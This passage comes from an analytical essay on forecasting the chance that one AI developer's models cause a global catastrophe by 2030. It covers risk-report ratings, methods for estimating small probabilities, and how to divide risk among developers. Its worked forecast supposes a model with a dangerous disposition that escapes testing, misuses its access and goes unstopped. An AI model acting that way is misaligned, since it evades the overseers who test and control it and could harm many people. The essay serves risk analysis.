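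There is an innocent explanation too. A company that bases its risk estimate on having found no misconduct will usually revise it upwards when it learns something new, because new evidence can reveal a missed incident but can't prove that none happened. Either way, a forecaster should expect most later corrections to be upwards and start a little above the published rating.

The evidence on the other side is also substantial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had cost the company money. For example, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Its strict biology classifiers also let competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

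The risk report contains much that a company protecting its image would have left out. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed so much. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst.

That suggests the report's admissions of failure deserve a good deal of trust, since Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them. Its descriptions of safeguards deserve somewhat less, and its overall rating deserves the least, because it depends most on judgement and is the part outsiders are most likely to quote. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. It may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent.

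### What a forecaster can infer from "low"

People who use the same words for probability often have very different numbers in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A change of rating is easier to interpret than the rating itself, but it still doesn't show how many times larger the estimated risk became. If "very low" meant less than 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1% (Anthropic has published no such boundaries), a move from one to the other could be an increase from 0.09% to 0.11%, or a 90-fold increase from 0.01% to 0.9%. Anthropic's remark that "very low" was still plausible suggests a small increase, but it doesn't show where on the scale the increase occurred.

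Anthropic's rating also mixes probability with severity, because it concerns expected harm. A 1% chance of an event that kills 8 million people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 800 million both amount to 80,000 expected deaths. They could get the same rating, but only the second is a risk of global catastrophe as defined here. Readers can't infer the probability of the worst outcome from expected harm without knowing how severe the likely outcomes are.

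How much the word should change a forecast depends on what the company would have published if the risk were higher. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the true risk is much higher than "low" suggests. She thinks the company would publish "low" 95% of the time if the rating were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong, because it had missed something or read the evidence too kindly. All three numbers are invented. After reading the report, her 10% should fall to

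0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

The rating is only slightly reassuring. If the report contains evidence she can check, or an outside reviewer with good access agrees with the rating, the 60% should be smaller and her doubt should fall further.

The rating also applies only to the models of July 2026. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its share sale that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". This is consistent with a rating of "low", because the warning is about future AI in general. The incentives differ too, because a company lists every conceivable danger in a prospectus so that investors cannot later complain that it hid one.

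A forecast to the end of 2030 has to include models that do not exist yet, and Anthropic's rating does not cover them. Even if Anthropic honestly rated the risk "low" in every future report, the risk would add up. If "low" meant, for illustration, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each six months, the chance over the four years from 2027 through 2030 would be 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%.

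## Estimating probabilities below one percent

Most published estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 lie between about 0.01% and 1%. Across that range, the expected number of deaths runs from 82,000 to 8.2 million. But both ends feel like "probably not", and there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters have to reason indirectly. They consider what the absence of catastrophes implies, extrapolate from smaller disasters, use rates from comparable cases, or start with a detailed argument for safety and allow for the chance that it is wrong.

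### No catastrophe so far

If an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/n, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on *p* when the event has not happened in *n* trials, and call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths could still have a true death rate of 1%.

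About five companies have each trained frontier models for about four years, which makes roughly 20 developer-years. None has caused a global catastrophe, so by the rule of three, the yearly rate for one developer could still be as high as about 15%. (The exact limit is 13.9%, because the rule is an approximation that works better with more trials.) Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

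Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of a limit. After *s* events in *n* trials, it puts the chance of an event in the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 developer-years with no events, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 22 (4.5%) chance of an event in the next one. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Few people would start with that assumption, because it implies even odds that the yearly rate is above 50%.

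Statisticians have other starting assumptions meant to be neutral, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that these give very different results when no event has been observed. After 20 trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability can be 13.3% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the assumption. They recommend basing the starting assumption on existing knowledge instead.

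Suppose a forecaster believes the yearly rate is about 0.1%, based on something other than the record of years without a catastrophe. If she is as sure as if she had seen one catastrophe in 1,000 developer-years, 20 more developer-years without one lower her estimate to 1 in 1,020, or 0.098%. If she gives her belief only the weight of ten developer-years of observation, the same 20 lower it to 0.033%.

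Using the upper limit to be cautious can lead a forecaster to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false alarm rate, but 5.3%, about three times as high, using Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate. A forecaster who assumed the highest plausible rate of false alarms from a developer's monitors would similarly take too little notice of a real alarm.

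*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that multiplying upper limits compounds their pessimism beyond the stated 5%. A forecaster who used the upper limit for all six links from misalignment to catastrophe would get a result far more pessimistic than any one of those limits.

The trials also differ from one another. Most of the 20 developer-years involved models much weaker than those of 2030 will be, so even a much longer record would be of little use for estimating the risk at the end of the window.

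### From 50 deaths to 820 million

Smaller disasters are more frequent, so a forecaster can estimate their probability first and then ask how many would grow. The sizes of wars and many natural disasters roughly follow a *power law*. Among events that kill at least x₀ people, the share that kill at least x is

(x₀ / x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly large events become rare. A smaller α means that more of them become enormous.

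Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a 15.5% chance of a major harm event by 2031. The threshold for such an event is 50 deaths, while a tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, roughly 16 million times as many.

| Tail exponent α | Share of events that reach 820 million deaths | Probability of global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 146 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4,050 | 0.004% |
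| 1 | 1 in 16.4 million | 0.000001% |

All three exponents are guesses, because there have been too few AI disasters to measure an exponent. The panel's answers imply small ones. Going from 15.5% to the panel's 0.08% for slow progress requires an α of about 0.32, and going from 15.5% to its 1% for rapid progress requires about 0.17. The experts may believe that AI disasters are unusually likely to become extreme, or they may never have compared their two answers.

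Forecasters could in principle test the guess for α against smaller disasters. If α is 0.3, about a quarter of the disasters that kill at least 50 people would kill at least 5,000, compared with a tenth if α is 0.5. But distinguishing between these values would take data from dozens of AI disasters.

The starting figure is also too high for this purpose, because the panel counted $100 billion in damage as major harm even if no one died. If purely financial disasters made up half the probability, the results in the table would halve, which is a small change compared with the effect of the choice of exponent.

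More seriously, one curve has to cover different mechanisms. The panel most often expected a major harm event to be a power failure or a cyberattack, and even a much larger one would not become an epidemic. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff extrapolated from recorded AI incidents to the death of all eight billion people. His estimates ranged from zero to about 0.1%, and he called the method tenuous and a poor fit.

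Extrapolation is hard even when the measurements are good. The forecasting group Samotsvety compared several estimates of the chance of a solar storm as strong as the 1859 storm, the largest on record. A curve fitted to recent, mostly smaller storms gave 0.7% per decade. Laplace's rule gave 11.3%, and reconstructions of older storms gave 6.4%. The group preferred the higher figures. For AI, forecasters would have neither a large past event nor decades of measurements.

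### Borrowing a rate from something similar

A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can serve as a first guess. Freitas-Groff collected many such classes to estimate the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070, and the results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Most of that range comes from the choice of comparison. If AI is like a newly arrived intelligent species, the relevant cases include the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. In one of his counts, up to 67% of species were lost. If AI is like other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae, the highest figure over 50 years is 0.056%. Comparing AI to earlier inventions that seemed threatening gives 0.6% to 6.3%, but none of those inventions caused extinction, so these figures depend mainly on the starting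 assumption, as estimates from Laplace's rule do.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other with its own preferred comparison. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of the usual classes helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a high estimate has to rely on. In his results, high estimates rely mostly on the comparison with humans and other animals.

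People have to decide whether to train the next model even though, as the critics rightly say, such comparisons cannot distinguish 0.1% from 1%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched despite warnings from engineers. The engineers had only rough expert judgement and no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

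The closest precedents may be the few occasions when scientists asked in advance whether their own experiment could destroy the world. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not.

In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this as an example of experts in a hard science getting a model wrong even though they knew the stakes were high.

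Particle colliders raised similar fears, including that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused equally violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

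Estimates of the risk from particle colliders drew on a natural record of similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, whose effects astronomers could observe. No such record exists for training frontier AI models, so a forecaster can't apply the tiny probabilities estimated for colliders to AI. She can still learn from how the arguments behind those estimates failed.

### Whether survival is biased evidence

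Five years after the collider began running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, every observer would live on a planet that had so far escaped them.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If planets were frequently destroyed, most observers should be on planets that formed early, before there had been much time for a disaster. The Earth formed fairly late. They concluded from this and the earlier physics that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

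The same bias affects forecasts of extinction from AI, because anyone alive to make a forecast will see a record with no extinction, however high the risk was. Philosophers dispute how much this weakens the evidence. The bias matters much less for a global catastrophe, which as many as nine tenths of humanity could survive. Many people would also be left to record smaller disasters and near misses.

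Twenty developer-years without a catastrophe are only 1.2 times as likely if the yearly rate is 0.1% as if it is 1%. This record is such weak evidence between the two rates that a forecaster who discarded all of it as biased would hardly need to change her forecast.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Physicists later considered whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Their main safety analysis gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind any such estimate is higher than that.

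Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Improving the report's calculation can't bring the total below one in a million unless it also makes a flaw less likely.

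Flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter when estimating very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. The analysis of strange matter needed around 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall, far more than the risk the analysis calculated.

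"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. People who argued that particle colliders were safe could at least rely on well-tested physics. No comparable theory predicts what dispositions training will leave in an AI model, so one in 1,000 would be much too low an estimate of the chance that a developer's safety argument is wrong. A figure like 10% seems easier to defend.

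Suppose a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of each step from training to catastrophe and gets 0.001%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that her reasoning is unsound (the numbers here are invented). Her overall estimate then hardly depends on the 0.001%. It is about 0.01% if the risk of catastrophe given unsound reasoning is 0.1%, about 0.1% if that risk is 1%, and about 1% if it is 10%.

The formula's main limit is that someone still has to estimate P(X | not A), and people usually make a detailed argument because they don't know how to estimate the risk without one. The value should usually be far below 100%, because an error in a safety argument doesn't mean that a catastrophe will happen. A forecaster could sensibly use the estimate she would have made without seeing the argument, but for AI that means going back to reference classes and extrapolation. The formula is therefore better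 for exposing overconfidence than for producing a number. If the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the total risk can be 0.001% only if the risk is below 0.01% when the argument is wrong, and she would need a separate reason to believe that.

An unknown error can make the true risk lower than the estimate as easily as higher, and Ord and colleagues agree that this is so in general. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error should usually raise it. For the same reason, someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe should usually lower her estimate. At an estimate of 5%, the correction could go either way.

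The method also seems to rule out every action, since no one can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so dropping one seems no more likely to do so than not dropping one. That answer does not apply to training frontier models, because people have described in some detail how training them could cause a catastrophe.

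Several independent arguments can support a lower probability than any one of them could alone. The black-hole analysis used three. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have endangered the Earth. If that was wrong too, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. Anthropic's arguments about hidden misalignment aren't independent, because they share the assumption that a misaligned model would show detectable signs of misalignment.

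### How the question changes the answer

All of these tools rely on someone's judgement of a small probability, and people's answers can vary enormously with how the question is asked. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. The institute then showed people from the same group the probabilities of several rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

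The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". Someone with a fixed level of worry would therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" form. But this effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000.

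The examples probably accounted for most of the effect. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, the institute's Ezra Karger said that when the institute removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on offer. These respondents may have meant only "as unlikely as possible". Karger also described an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

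Knowing the probability of one rare event can also help people estimate another. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The right answer is about one in 50,000. It's less clear whether comparisons like this would improve estimates of the risk from AI.

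Karger had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to thinking about probabilities, so the effect should be smaller, but even a tenfold shift would matter for figures like 0.01% and 0.1%. Stating every estimate as chances in a million is a practical precaution. The panel's 0.08% and 1% become 800 and 10,000 in a million, which are easier to compare than "1 in 1,250" and "1 in 100".

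### Combining several people's answers

Suppose five forecasters give 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is 2.2%, and the 10% forecast accounts for nine tenths of the mean. The gap is wide for small probabilities because an answer can be hundreds of times the median but can't fall more than 0.1 percentage points below it.

The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety uses, is also about 0.1% in this example. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so an extremely low answer can affect it as much as an extremely high one. If the lowest forecaster said one in a billion instead of 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall to about 0.016%, while the ordinary mean would barely change. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others said.

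The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has a different theory of how the world works, and each theory is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is the ordinary mean of their forecasts. If they agree about the world but are bad at turning a feeling of "very unlikely" into a number, the median or the geometric mean is better, because it reduces the influence of careless answers. The survey of the public suggests that this difficulty with numbers is common. The persistent disagreements between sceptics and worried experts look more like differences in theory.

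Asking more people may not produce a stable estimate. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in expert forecasts appear to have very fat tails, and used simulations to show that averages of such numbers may not converge. An average of probabilities must eventually converge because probabilities can't exceed 100%, but if a small panel's answers span several orders of magnitude, one new member could still raise the average several-fold.

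A forecaster should look at the individual answers before using any average. If the mean is far above the median, she needs to know who gave the high answers and why.

### Why 300 questions are only a start

It would be easier to decide whose answers to trust if forecasters had track records with small probabilities. Suppose one of them gives 1% to each of *n* independent questions, another gives 0.1%, and none of the events happens. The results favour the second forecaster by

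(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ to 1

This ratio is only 1.4 to 1 for 38 questions, the number the institute could score from its 2022 tournament by mid-2025, and about 15 to 1 for 300 questions. If 1% were the right probability, all 300 questions would resolve as no only about 5% of the time, as the rule of three implies.

Even then, a single event among the 300 questions would cut the ratio from 15 to about 1.5, making the test inconclusive. If 0.1% were the right figure, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one event. The questions also have to be independent, and 300 questions about AI in the next few years would not be, because the same burst of progress could change many of the answers.

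The choice of scoring rule affects how much forecasters gain from estimating small probabilities accurately. If the true probability is 0.1%, saying 1% adds only 0.000081 to a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds more than 120 times as much, so a forecaster who wants a good score would do better to spend her time on likelier events. The logarithmic score, which penalises her by −log of the probability she gave to what happened, reduces that ratio to about three, but using it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%.

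Researchers can get enough questions by asking about events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Karger hopes to move on to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, though technology might change the current base rate by then.

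## Assigning part of the total risk to one developer

Almost every published forecast of an AI catastrophe covers models from all developers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, and that forecast included catastrophes from any model, whether Anthropic's newest or one that anybody can download. Someone who assigns the full 1% to each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI counts the same risk five times.

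To estimate one company's risk, a forecaster needs its *causal share*, the part of the total risk that comes from its models. There is little direct evidence about shares, but the plausible range is narrower than the range for the total. A leading developer's share is unlikely to be below 5% and can't exceed 100%, a factor of 20, while estimates of the total differ by a factor of 100.

### Dividing the total

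The simplest method is to divide the risk equally among frontier developers, so if there are five, each gets 20%. This is a reasonable start for somebody who knows nothing about the companies, but the result depends on how many count as frontier developers. Other methods use facts about each company, such as how much computing power it has, how many people use its models, how long it has the most capable model, and how well its safeguards work.

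The table applies some of these methods to three invented developers from 2027 to 2030. A accounts for 50% of all use, B for 30% and C for 20%. A has the most capable model for the first three years, and B does in 2030. Compared with A's safeguards, B's let dangerous requests through twice as often and C's ten times as often.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 33% | 33% | 33% |
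| Use | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Time in the lead | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Time in the lead, if the hazard rate triples each year | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| Use, weighted by how often safeguards fail | 16% | 19% | 65% |

Each developer has the largest share under at least one method, so a forecaster needs a reason for choosing one.

For most misuse, the last row is the best guide, because an attacker needs a model that is available and will answer. It probably still understates C's share, since attackers seek out the weakest safeguards. For example, Anthropic caught one platform automatically sending refused questions to a competitor's model. A government stealing a model wants the most capable one, so for theft, a developer's time in the lead and the security of its weights matter more than its number of users.

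Time in the lead is also a suitable measure for assigning misalignment risk, where the main concern is a very capable model with broad access inside the company that trained it. Such a model may have no customers, as with Anthropic's Model 2. Each year needs to be weighted by its share of the total risk. A leads for three quarters of the period but has only about a third of the risk, because two thirds of the risk falls in 2030, when A is not in the lead. Computing power is a useful second measure, since a company with more chips can run more agents. Time in the lead gives C zero risk, which is too low, because a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors could be more dangerous than the leader.

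A forecaster can use a different method for each kind of risk and add the results. If misuse made up 60% of the total and misalignment 40%, A's share would be 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 32.5%, or about 23%.

### Causal share and counterfactual risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 1% and one developer's causal share is 30%. Its models then account for a 0.3% risk of catastrophe. But the total risk would not necessarily be 0.3 percentage points lower if the developer had never trained them. Some attackers would use another company's model instead, and a rival's model might develop a similar fault.

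If there is a 60% chance that another developer's model would have led to a similar event anyway, only 40% of the 0.3% depends on this developer:

1% × 30% × (1 − 60%) = 0.12%

This is the *counterfactual risk*, or how much lower the total risk would be if that developer did not train its models. It is less than half of the 0.3%. A forecaster who publishes one of these figures should say which one it is.

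### Why the shares may not add up

Suppose criminals use one developer's model to hack a second developer and steal its model's weights, then use the stolen model to design a pathogen. If they needed both models to carry out the attack, each developer's share should include the full risk of that attack.

If the total risk is 1%, made up of 0.4% that requires only A's models, 0.3% that requires only B's, and 0.3% that requires both, then the risk that requires A's models is 0.7% and the risk that requires B's is 0.6%. These add up to 1.3% because the joint 0.3% correctly counts toward each company, since stopping either one would prevent it.

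Someone who needs the parts to add up to the total, perhaps to divide the cost of insurance, can split the joint risk equally, which gives A 0.55% and B 0.45%. Game theorists call the general method the Shapley value. But A's board should use 0.7%, because that is how much the total risk would fall if only A stopped and nobody replaced it.

Substitutes have the opposite effect. If attackers could have used either company's model for everything, each company would have a counterfactual risk of zero, even though stopping both would remove the entire 1%.

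Real cases will mix the two. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that people could do more harm with two models of slightly different abilities than with either model alone.

### How soon another model would arrive

The 60% chance that a similar event would happen anyway was invented, but there is some evidence about what it should be. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. An attacker who could not use the leading model would therefore soon have an open one of similar ability.

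Even a short wait reduces the risk before a fixed deadline if the hazard rate is rising. If the rate grows by a factor *g* each year, and an equally dangerous replacement arrives *L* months later, the fraction of the risk that remains is about

g^(−L/12)

If the rate triples each year, a three-month lag leaves 76% of the risk, a six-month lag leaves 58%, and a one-year lag leaves 33%. The invented 60% corresponds to a lag of about five and a half months. If the rate rises ninefold each year, a three-month lag leaves only 58%, so a developer is harder to replace when progress is fast.

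Three months is probably too short for this calculation. Epoch's estimate is more than a year old, and an open model that matches a closed one on general benchmarks may be worse at the few skills an attacker needs. Developers also have their models before the public does, by about four months for Anthropic's Mythos-class models. An open model that caught up three months after such a release would be seven months behind the developer, which leaves 53% of the risk. This longer lag applies to harm that begins inside the company.

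The lag also depends partly on the leading developer, because rivals can learn from its models by training on their outputs, which is called distillation. National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developer MiniMax moved nearly half of its distillation traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. The Frontier Model Forum's industry briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many of the original's outputs the copier can get. Without the leading model, the copiers would have learned from a weaker one and been further behind. The measured lag therefore makes the leader look more replaceable than it is.

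Rival closed developers matter too. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a "several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos-class models. That suggests a rival could replace the leader within a year.

For misuse, a replacement probability of 60% or more seems reasonable, because many attackers can wait for another model, and an open one suits them better. The probability should be lower for misalignment, because a rival's model with the same abilities would not necessarily have the same fault or the same access.

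### Speeding up rivals or making them safer

The calculation so far assumes that the other developers would have behaved the same way without this one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged several ways it might be speeding them up. Rivals can distil its models, learn from leaks, or work out how it achieved an improvement. Its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

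Anthropic does not consider it obvious that faster AI progress increases the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and less time for governments to regulate them, but Anthropic argues that it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Very advanced AI might also arrive while chips are still relatively scarce, which would limit how suddenly it could improve further. The company nevertheless called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that its risks were low.

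A developer can also make its rivals safer or more dangerous. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic first published in 2023, and that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, explained in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he had hoped voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

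A developer's small indirect effects can matter as much as its direct one. In the earlier example, the total risk would fall from 1% to 0.88% without the developer, so its counterfactual risk is 0.12%. Suppose the developer has also brought everyone else's progress forward by one month, and the hazard rate triples each year. The total risk without it would then be about 0.80%, and its counterfactual risk would be 0.20%. If instead its example on safety has cut everyone else's risk by a tenth, the total risk without it would be about 0.98%, and its counterfactual risk would be only 0.02%. A slightly larger effect on its rivals' safety would make the figure negative, meaning that the company was making the world safer by training frontier models. Nobody can measure these effects accurately enough to tell whether that is the case.

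### Absolute and marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has relied more openly on this kind of comparison since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that April, distinguishes the absolute risk its models pose after safeguards from their marginal risk, which is close to counterfactual risk. It describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that a company's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

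Anthropic's previous policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, although a footnote let it relax its safeguards if a rival took the same risks without equivalent protection. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It commits to delay in narrower circumstances. For example, it would delay if it had, or was about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also delay if its competitors could show strong safety measures and its own fell short of theirs.

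The policy also contains checks on the use of marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if it thinks their marginal risk is small. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

Anthropic has reasons for staying at the frontier besides the claim that someone else would build the same models. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" and says a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier. In the February report, Anthropic argued that it can make safety measures practical enough for rivals to copy only by using them while competing. It also thinks policymakers take its warnings more seriously because it builds leading models.

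Every developer can make the same argument. Williams and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. As an invented example, suppose five similar developers together create a 1% risk, and the departure of any one would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is small, but the five marginal risks add up to only 0.25 percentage points. The remaining three quarters of the risk would also disappear if all five stopped, yet no developer counts it, because each treats the risk from the other four as unavoidable.

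The comparison is also hard to make honestly. A company has to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and if it overestimates the abilities or underestimates the safeguards, it has an excuse to relax its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could lead many others to lower their standards at once, or that small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that a company that wants a safety case badly enough can always produce one that convinces itself.

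Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, and they prefer an honest account of it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Their point is fair. Every developer can make the same argument, and it may still be true for each of them. Marginal risk is the right figure for a company that controls only its own decisions, provided the figure includes the company's effects on rivals. A government that could impose the same rule on all five developers should consider the total risk of 1%.

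## A worked forecast, and how to revise and use it

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 wants to estimate how likely one hypothetical leading developer's models are to cause a global catastrophe that begins by the end of 2030. She uses two methods, because each has faults that the other partly avoids. In the first, she starts from published estimates for the whole industry and works down to one company. In the second, she multiplies together the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. The two survey medians below come from a source. She made up every other input, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

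### From the industry down to one developer

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For moderate progress, the forecaster assumes 0.28%, which is the geometric mean of the other two. She gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%:

0.3 × 0.08% + 0.5 × 0.28% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.36%

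More than half of this risk comes from the rapid scenario. The total covers all developers, so she multiplies it by the developer's causal share, which she puts at 30%, and gets 0.11%.

### From the steps up

The second method needs no share, because every step already concerns this developer's models. For misalignment, she estimates four steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

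- The developer trains a model with a dangerous disposition, its tests miss it, and the model gets access that it could use to do serious harm (30%).
- The model uses that access in a way that could lead to mass death (5%).
- Nobody stops it in time (10%).
- The harm grows until it has killed more than a tenth of humanity (5%).

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0075%

She sets the first figure fairly high because reckless dispositions survived both training and testing in the 2026 incidents. She keeps it well below 100% because none of those dispositions was bad enough to start a catastrophe. The last figure is close to a pure guess.

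For misuse, she considers only an engineered pandemic:

- A group capable of making a new pandemic weapon tries to, and gets substantial help from the developer's model (30%).
- The attempt succeeds, and would have failed without a frontier model (5%).
- The group uses the weapon, or accidentally releases it, by the end of 2030 (5%).
- The disease kills more than a tenth of humanity (2%).

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0015%

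Together the two chains give 0.009%, about a twelfth of the result from the surveys. She then allows for argument failure. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her reasoning is badly wrong, and that the true risk would then be 0.5%:

0.9 × 0.009% + 0.1 × 0.5% ≈ 0.058%

About 86% of this comes from the chance that she is wrong. The eight steps she worked through contribute only 0.008 percentage points.

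### Pooling the two results

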